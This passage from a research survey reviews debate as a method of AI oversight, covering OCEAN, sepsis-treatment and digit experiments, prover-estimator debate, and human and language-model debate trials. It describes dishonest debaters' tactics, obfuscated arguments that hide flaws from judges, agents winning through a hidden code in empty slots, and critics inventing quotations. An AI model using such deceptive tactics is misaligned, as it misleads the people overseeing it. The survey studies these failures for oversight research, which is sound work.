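In OCEAN, a system by Teoh and colleagues, the agents cooperate instead of competing. OCEAN also makes the debate part of the classifier, but it uses whole objects instead of codes. A network first divides the picture into "slots", each meant to hold one object. Two agents then take turns choosing a slot and naming a class. Both receive a higher reward when their confidence in the true class is high. In the main version, the debate ends when they name the same class with more than 70% confidence. If they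 never agree, OCEAN gives no answer.

The researchers tested OCEAN on artificial scenes, including those in CLEVR-Hans, a dataset designed to reveal whether a classifier has learned a misleading shortcut. One class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every training image of that class, but it can be another colour in the final test. A classifier that has learned to look for grey will fail on scenes where the cube is another colour.

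On the version with three classes, the agents agreed on 97.9% of images with the training colours and were right on 78.5%. When the colours could vary, they agreed on 97.1% and were right on 52.6%. The 26-point drop in accuracy was therefore almost undetectable from their agreement.

Teoh and colleagues attribute much of the drop to slots that mix up an object's size, colour and shape. However, a simple network that read all the slots at once scored 86.6% with the training colours and 85.6% without them. Its slots were trained differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that the game caused part of the problem. In one example, the agents were very confident after choosing only a large grey cube, without checking for the cylinder that the class also requires. Ending the game at the first confident agreement encourages this shortcut. An opponent with a reason to point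 out the missing cylinder might have prevented it.

Cooperation also let the agents succeed for the wrong reasons during development. When Teoh trained the whole system together, slots that contained no object began to carry enough information to identify the class, so the agents could win by choosing empty slots that explained nothing. This resembles the private code in which sea meant "boat" and sky meant "island", and OCEAN has no adversary to expose it. Teoh switched to training the two parts in alternation, which kept the slots tied to objects. Even so, 21.6% of the slots chosen by the main version on Multi-dSprites, a collection of simple coloured shapes, were empty. Teoh thinks this is because those pictures contain few objects for the number of slots.

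The agents' choice of slots could also transmit such a code. Before the game starts, the part of each agent that chooses slots processes all of them, while the part that names the class receives only the chosen ones. The choice could therefore carry information about objects that never appear in the explanation. Replacing the agents' choices with a neutral selection of slots, and retraining only the part that names the class, would show how much accuracy depends on this.

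### What people could tell from the explanations

Teoh and colleagues showed participants an explanation and asked them to guess which class the model had predicted and to rate the explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements about qualities such as clarity and relevance. The study targeted students and researchers, and some participants were Teoh's friends. The table shows how often participants guessed the class correctly on two datasets, and the average rating. CLEVR-Hans7 is the version with seven classes.

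| Explanation | Multi-dSprites | CLEVR-Hans7 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM on slots | 85% | 81% | 3.2 |

OCEAN did best, but the survey used different pictures for each method, which may explain some of the differences. Four of the five methods scored 96% or more on CLEVR-Hans7, which made them hard to tell apart. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the advantage may not extend to real photographs, where objects are harder to separate.

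Survey participants rated whether an explanation would help people identify errors or biases, and OCEAN averaged 4.3. The survey didn't test whether they could find an error. In the R2D2 quiz, people at least had to judge whether statements were true. Kori and colleagues report no test of FAX with people and suggest asking experts to work out what the codes mean. Thauvin and colleagues showed that developers could use the dialogues to correct a classifier, but those developers had designed the system themselves.

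A more useful trial would give people explanations of both right and wrong decisions and ask them to predict the classifier's answer for a changed picture, such as the same scene with a blue cube instead of the grey one. People would expect the answer to change if they understood that the classifier relied on the colour grey, but not if they had only learned to read the label from the explanation.

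## Debate results used as a training reward

The 2018 proposal uses the judge's verdict as a training reward, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats this as a possible way to make AI systems honest. Most early experiments did not train debaters on the verdict. R2D2's agents did learn from a judge's scores, but that judge kept learning from true labels.

Two projects that did not use language models each trained a system on the outcomes of debates, instead of true labels or a hand-written reward, and then measured the quality of the system's own answers or decisions. One project worked with handwritten digits and the other with hospital treatments.

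### A digit classifier that never saw a label

At the 2019 AI Safety Camp, Kovařík's team used debates to train a network to read whole MNIST images. For each image, the network proposed a digit, and two search programs debated the proposal before a judge that saw only six pixels. The program opposing the proposal didn't have to commit to a rival digit. If the proposed digit won, training adjusted the network's weights to favor it; otherwise the weights stayed the same.

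The network trained here is separate from the debaters. In the 2018 proposal, the same agent chooses an answer and argues for it, but the team separated these jobs because they can require different skills.

Training was stable, and the network's accuracy ended up well above the honest debater's win rate in the debates it learned from. The team thought this was probably because some of the debates' errors cancelled out. If the judge accepts "9" for one picture of a 4 and "1" for another, but accepts "4" for most of them, the network can still learn what a 4 looks like.

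The update rule probably helped as well, because rejecting a true label only wastes an image, while accepting a false one trains the network on a wrong label. The honest win rate reflects only the first kind of error.

The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, so it named each wrong digit about 4.5% of the time on average. The table applies those rates to 1,000 debates in which both sides pick pixels at random.

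| Network's proposals that are right | True labels accepted | False labels accepted | Accepted labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| 50% | 297 | 23 | 93% |
| 90% | 535 | 5 | 99% |

As the network improves, nearly everything it learns is correct, even though the true digit still loses two debates in five. The last row is too optimistic, because a network that already reads most digits correctly will mostly make plausible mistakes, such as calling a 4 a 9. The judge accepts those more often than 4.5% of the time, and consistent errors like these don't cancel out.

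Random play is a realistic assumption for this experiment. To save computing power, the team gave its debaters only 100 rollouts per move, compared with 10,000 in the original game, and noted that this should work about as well as training on random debates. They expected much better accuracy from stronger debaters but did not test this. The result shows that a network can learn from an unreliable judge and surpass it, but not that the debaters contributed anything. Training a control network on the same judge's answers to random pixels would test whether they did.

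The network was trained without true labels, but the judge had been trained on millions of labelled sets of pixels. In the analogy with human oversight, the judge's training represents what a person already knows about simple evidence, which is fair to assume. But anyone with those labels could have trained the network on them directly.

### One debate for each treatment

Irving and colleagues suggested that a system acting step by step would need one debate per action. They also suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) combined these ideas in a study of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs.

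The study used the records of 18,585 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, and divided each record into four-hour steps. At each step, a program called a policy receives 44 facts about the patient, such as heart rate, platelet count and age. It selects one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. There are therefore 25 possible treatments at each step.

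A baseline policy learned from a clinical reward alone. It gained 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller adjustments along the way for organ failure and for lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen.

A second policy, which the researchers call justifiable, also learned from debates. One agent argued for the treatment under review and the other for the treatment the baseline policy would have chosen. They took turns revealing measurements until each had shown three. The judge, a small neural network that saw only those six measurements, scored both treatments. The debate reward was +5 if the treatment under review scored higher, −5 if it scored lower and 0 if the scores were equal. The policy's total reward at each step was

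*r* = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward.

Setting λ to 0 gives the baseline policy, and setting it to 1 removes the clinical reward. If λ is 0.5 and the clinical reward is −1, the total reward for a treatment is 2 when it wins the debate and −3 when it doesn't.

The judge learned from pairs of treatments in which one was marked as better. Writing *J*(*a*, *e*) for the score it gives treatment *a* on evidence *e*, the probability that it prefers treatment *a*₀ to treatment *a*₁ is

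exp *J*(*a*₀, *e*) / (exp *J*(*a*₀, *e*) + exp *J*(*a*₁, *e*)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% probability of preferring the first treatment. Training adjusted the scores to make the marked treatments more probable.

Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's actual treatment to another picked at random, but no doctor stated these preferences. The judge model was trained on random measurements, like the digit judge, and then kept fixed. Given six random measurements from new patients, it identified the clinician's treatment 65% of the time, and given four, about 59%. Guessing would score 50%.

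### Evidence that survives an opponent

The researchers trained the debating agents in one of two ways. In self-play, an agent argued against a frozen copy of itself, which the researchers replaced every 100,000 steps. In maxmin, the opponent was a separate network that received 100,000 training steps for every 4,000 the main agent did, so the main agent always faced an opponent that had adapted to it. For comparison, the researchers trained an isolated agent that looked for the measurements that best supported a treatment.

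They then trained a "confuser" against each finished agent. The agent and its confuser each supplied three measurements, and the confuser tried to turn the judge against the clinician's treatment. The table shows how often the judge still preferred that treatment across 1,000 games.

| Who chose the evidence for the clinician's treatment | No confuser | With a confuser |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random measurements) | 65% | – |
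| Isolated agent | almost 90% | 38% |
| Agents trained by self-play or maxmin | almost 90% | about 85% |

The right-hand column gives the study's best evidence for training with an opponent. An agent that had never faced an opponent chose evidence that looked equally convincing on its own but was easily undermined. A confuser made the judge less accurate than a coin toss by presenting three well-chosen true measurements.

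The isolated agent had to show all its measurements first, while the others could respond to the confuser during the debate. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because another isolated agent that took turns with its confuser did even worse. However, that agent had trained to choose six measurements and could show only three.

The figure of almost 90% is weaker evidence about oversight. It measures how often the judge accepted the clinician's treatment when an agent picked evidence in its favour, and a judge that is easily persuaded to accept any treatment would also score well. There is no comparison with how often the same agents could get the judge to accept the random alternative, which matters because a reward is useful only if good treatments win more often than bad ones.

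Sukovic and Radanovic also gave the judge, as evidence, the six measurements that SHAP ranked highest, which raised its accuracy to only about 70%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained to convince this judge, whereas SHAP is designed to explain the policy.

### What the treatment policy learned

As expected, the judge strongly favoured the policies trained with debate rewards over the baseline policy, because they were trained to win that judge's approval. Patients' outcomes are a more independent measure.

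The researchers estimated the policies' performance from the records of patients held back from training, without using the policies to treat anyone. They gave more weight to patients whose clinicians had acted as the policy would have. They report that debate rewards hardly reduced clinical performance, and that even the policy trained only on debates remained competitive. They also plot a trade-off between performance and justifiability, but don't state its size. The held-back group had about 2,800 patients, of whom about 170 would have died at the overall death rate of just over 6%. With so few deaths, a modest increase would be hard to detect.

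For every policy, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians gave doses close to those the policy recommended. Sukovic and Radanovic take this as a sign that the policies may be valid. But the sickest patients may receive unusual doses and die more often, in which case any policy that recommended typical doses would show the same pattern.

A more informative comparison replaced the debates with a judge that saw all 44 measurements. Policies trained with the two kinds of reward ranked the clinician's treatment above a random one about equally often, although the debates revealed only six measurements. As λ increased, the policies trained with the full-information judge seemed to gain an advantage in estimated clinical performance. The study lacks a policy rewarded by the same judge on six random measurements. The digit classifier learned well from roughly that kind of signal, so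 random evidence might have been enough here too.

The preferences are a bigger problem because they trained the judge to treat the clinician as right in every case, even when the patient died. A debate over this judge's verdict can reveal which measurements make a treatment resemble a clinician's choice, but it can't reveal that the clinician made a mistake.

Training the policy entirely on hospital records makes this worse, because it could receive rewards only for treatments that clinicians had given. Each training debate therefore compared the clinician's treatment with the baseline policy's choice. If the judge had reproduced its assigned preferences perfectly, the debate reward would have been +5 whenever the two treatments differed and 0 whenever they matched. The researchers could have calculated this reward from the records without running any debates, and comparing the result with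 their own would have shown what the debates added.

The study still shows that agents can learn to debate and that a policy can learn from the results. It would be stronger evidence about oversight if doctors had judged the treatments, or if the judge had learned from a simulated disease whose best treatment the researchers knew.

### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

A dishonest debater that writes its own claims can break a false claim into many smaller ones, so that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the false part. The agents in the sepsis study couldn't do this because they picked from a fixed list of 44 facts.

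*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game to prevent obfuscated arguments. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then divides the subclaim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check. The estimator never has to find the flaw in an argument, but its probabilities must be well calibrated, meaning about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% should be true. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against a strong response.

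Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this game by training separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to play the two roles. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, often several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two much larger commercial models served as the oracle, which checked claims repeatedly and took the majority vote.

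The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and *y* is 1 if the oracle judged the subclaim true and 0 if not. Always answering 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 per subclaim. The prover earned rewards for exposing poor estimates and for dividing claims in ways that led to correct answers. Training updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step.

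Almost nothing improved during training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalty fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed. Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would have behaved much the same.

The subclaims were also poor. In one debate from a larger, 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the second wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near one half at every stage, even though it could read the passage. Checking the last claim in such a chain gives little information about the original answer, so the rewards became noisy, which made it harder for either side to improve.

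Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that a game can have a good equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't reach. That is a reasonable concern, but too little training could also explain their result. The prover was updated once every five steps, so 100 steps gave it only about 20 updates, and its reward also included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 steps.

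In their abstract, Guan and Hou go further and claim that the agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. But the prover barely changed, so it can't have converged on much. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate, but report no answer accuracy for either baseline or for the trained system. They acknowledge that they never tested whether the game achieves its purpose of preventing hidden flaws.

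The estimator in this experiment also learned from labels supplied by models far more capable than either player, so it did not test whether a weaker supervisor can oversee stronger models.

Unlike Guan and Hou, Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge first and froze it, so the debaters in their sepsis study had a stable target. This may explain why those agents learned. Guan and Hou now recommend a similar approach. They would first make sure the oracle's answers are consistent, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then train both sides together.

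### Learning from a judge that makes mistakes

More capable language models have learned from debate rewards. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, a single model learned to act as both solver and critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the game stable. They tested for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared by matching solvers from different points in training against critics from slightly earlier and later. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

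The critic had to keep learning too. In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The search programs in the digit experiment didn't learn either, but they searched for a new reply to every proposal, so they could adapt to the network's mistakes.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used true labels to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained to classify them. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy.

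However, a bad judge didn't always ruin the solver. When the researchers weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge often believed them. But the solver soon stopped following the instruction to mislead, and its accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in debates without that instruction. The digit estimate suggests that a system can learn to give correct answers even when many of them go unrewarded, as long as wrong answers are rewarded even less often.

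## Experiments with people as debaters

Human debaters can make things up, unlike agents that can only choose among existing pixels, paths or sentences. They can also explain why a fact matters, ask what an opponent meant and point out a contradiction. Trials with human debaters therefore let researchers directly examine, for the first time, whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

### What a single pixel could settle

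In the cat-or-dog game that Irving and colleagues tried in 2018, a coin flip decides which debater must lie about the hidden photograph. The debaters can talk freely, draw boxes to show the judge where things are, and reveal one real pixel each.

One player later published an account of several games. Most of the information came from the boxes and what the debaters said, such as where the eyes and nose were or that a patch of fur was orange. Once the honest debater had marked the eyes and nose, the dishonest debater usually struggled to describe a different animal that fitted them. The pixels were much less informative. A pale pixel could be a whisker, white fur or light on dark fur, so it couldn't show whether the animal had whiskers. Pixels were most useful for the eyes, because if one debater claimed a narrow upright pupil and the other a round one, some pixel had to be dark in one version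 and light in the other.

In one game, a debater revealed a dark grey pixel as part of a pupil, and the opponent replied with a nearly black one beside it. Both colours were reported truthfully, and the lie was about what they meant. An unused pixel therefore counts as a concession only when a pixel can refute the disputed claim. The same player argued honestly that a photograph showed a cat because dogs never have tortoiseshell coats. A liar could have invented a similar rule, and no pixel would have exposed it.

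The group thought that honest players had an advantage when everyone talked quickly, because a liar has to check each new statement against the earlier ones. These are impressions from a few games, and a program that can invent a complete false picture before speaking might not have this difficulty.

### Physics puzzles and evasive answers

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debates about physics. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

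The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They chose this high target because honesty should have a large, systematic advantage if the theory is right. In their early debates, people exchanged short messages with few other rules. Even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably get the right answer.

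Dishonest debaters were good at avoiding the weak parts of their case. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating their best points.

The team responded by adding rules, which Barnes and Christiano list in *Debate update*.

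| Dishonest tactic | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions | Each round covers one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decides the debate |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a phrase means | Debaters may cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent |
| Returning to the same question repeatedly | Choosing the next claim to debate costs part of the debater's score |
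| Overstating certainty | The score depends on the probabilities that debaters give |

Cross-examination dealt with arguments in which a dishonest debater can switch between two meanings of a term, depending on which step the opponent attacks. For example, a debater could argue that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase.

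Under the new rule, the honest debater can put the question to a copy of the opponent from before the attack. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later, so it either commits to one or gives inconsistent answers that the honest debater can show to the judge. People can't be copied as programs can, so the team suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

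The logarithmic scoring rule removes a different incentive, the incentive to exaggerate confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome simply wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater loses so much in the other 2% of cases that the honest debater does better on average.

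The trials were small, and the team kept changing the rules as it found new problems, so the results are more useful for identifying ways to defeat debate than for estimating how often it fails.

### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument problem. It arises when a long argument for a false answer contains only a few wrong steps and neither debater knows which ones they are. The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Prover-estimator debate was later designed to prevent this problem.

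Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the debaters can't factor it but know from a standard test that it isn't prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the liar claims that it is prime and supports this with two further claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none from X up to its square root. The liar picks X so that the smaller of the two real factors seems equally likely to be on either side of X.

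One of the claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is, so the best move is to guess. The liar then divides the chosen range in the same way, and the honest debater guesses again. After ten rounds, the chance that every guess was right is 1 in 1,024. The debate has almost certainly ended on a true claim, so the liar wins.

In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob avoided this problem only because he could count them himself.

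The liar can also make the same accusation, insisting that the honest side's proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then faces two long arguments, and neither debater can locate the error they claim is in the other's. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring the number. They are worried because they believe they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied in the physics debates. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the dishonest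 debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

Judges can't identify these arguments by length alone, because honest arguments can also be long. Two honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half finished. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

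They concluded that debate can support an argument only if the debaters could find even a single flaw in it, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. When the debaters must also work in polynomial time, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use random numbers. This is a serious loss because the original hope was to check arguments far too large for anyone to write out.

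It is less clear how well the physics arguments hide their flaws, since nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for them.

### Arguments that didn't help readers

Two trials at New York University tested written debates on a larger scale. The questions came from QuALITY, and most of the passages were science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

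For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for persuading a judge, and it was five times as large for a wrong answer as for a right one because wrong answers are harder to defend.

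The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, and all of them could search the story. Some also saw both sides' quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had chosen three kinds of wrong answers: those that had misled hurried readers, those that careful readers had rated most tempting, and those that met both criteria. The table shows judge accuracy for each.

| What judges saw | Misled hurried readers | Tempting to careful readers | Both |
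|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues saw no clear effect overall. Of the 91 judges who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments or stopped using them.

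The arguments also had little chance to help. Judges took a median of 54 seconds with the quotations alone and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments take about 40 seconds to read, so many judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested debate under more favorable conditions. Ten writers added a reply to each argument. The researchers kept the 16 most accurate of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and they could decline to answer.

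Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the opening ones and 72.2% after the replies. The differences weren't statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges gave wrong answers to about 13% of questions, with or without arguments.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. In a sample the researchers read, 90% of the replies supporting right answers and 85% of those supporting wrong ones addressed the opposing argument. The questions may have been part of the problem. Some had a plainly false alternative, but others asked about things like a story's mood, where both answers were defensible and one was only somewhat better.

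### Skilled debaters and a judge who can't read the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same collection. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and 12 of them were undergraduates on the university's debate team. The judge never saw the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

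After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who assigns 50% to the right answer and stops immediately scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who assigns it 90% scores about −0.25 and one who assigns it 10% scores about −3.4, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

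The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and repeated both with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. All the judges were people.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
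| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

The ten-point lead for human debate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate also needed less evidence, revealing 3.5% of the story on average compared with 5.8% for consultancy. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than they would have by saying 50% and stopping.

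Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. The percentages for failed sessions come from only about 25 consultancies and 25 debates.

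Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to make fewer mistakes as they improve. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that those in their study may have missed winning strategies. They started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, with a somewhat different mix of participants. They checked whether such differences could explain the result, but a trial that assigned people to both conditions from the start would be more convincing.

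The judges had no strong opinions about these fictional stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19, and AI systems argued the cases. Debate again led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant argued against what they already believed.

### Why the reading trials disagree

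The trials' results conflict less than their titles imply, because the trials compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the quotations and can search the story, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opponents are better than one adviser who has to lie half the time. The judges in the second study started out close to 50% on nearly every question, so a single adviser raised accuracy by about 24 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10.

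Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so their trial can't show how much of the 84% came from well-chosen quotations. Some of it probably did, because quotations produced the only gain in the one-turn trial, and machine-selected sentences alone also helped readers in the experiment by Perez and colleagues.

Time limits seem to explain little. In the pilot for the one-turn trial, accuracy hardly changed between limits of 60 and 120 seconds, and the two-turn trial showed no benefit even with five minutes. Access to the story is a better explanation, and Michael and colleagues suggest it themselves. Judges who can search the text have less reason to trust an argument that may be deceptive than judges who must rely on what the debaters say.

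They also suggest that letting judges ask questions helped. But Khan and colleagues later found that interactive debates brought no improvement with either human or language-model judges, so this was probably not the main cause. Open-ended length may have mattered more, because Michael and colleagues' debaters always had to expect another reply, while writers in the earlier trials knew exactly when the exchange would end.

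The evidence on debaters' skill is suggestive but weak. With GPT-4 in place of people, debate no longer had an advantage, even though the judges still couldn't see the stories. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

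Michael and colleagues infer that judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy as the people or models arguing become more skilled. Accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy when people argued instead of GPT-4, but neither difference is statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests that a contrast this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

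### The same question with language models

Language models let researchers vary access to information across many more questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge. On these tasks, every judge did better with a debate than alone except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better. So hidden information helps debate only if the judge can use what the debaters reveal.

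The results were different on the five text tasks with nothing hidden, which included mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. One result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks.

This fits the human trials fairly well. Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks the text and would otherwise rely on an unreliable adviser. It seems to help least when the judge can already see everything and would otherwise answer alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training partly explains the weak results, because it prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates. People may be better prepared to judge, which would fit the contrast Carro and colleagues found between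 human judges and weaker models.

Debate can sometimes help model judges too when nothing is hidden from them, as in the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposed solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right or wrong. The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy and, among the judge's correct verdicts, how often it worked through the problem itself.

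| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

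The Qwen gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The three successful pairings gained 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in plain accuracy. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

These results weaken the view that debate is only a way of passing on hidden facts. They are less informative about dishonest debaters, because the critic was free to agree and was not trained to win. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge may only have learned which solutions a better classifier labelled wrong. A critic rewarded for persuasion might be less reliable.

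In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the replies in 94% to 99% of cases. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. The replies in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn trial didn't help either.

Replies may matter more once training rewards critics for winning. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to the critic but deliberately weakened the judge. The solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no replies. Some critics in these experiments invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and a solver can point that out only if it can reply.
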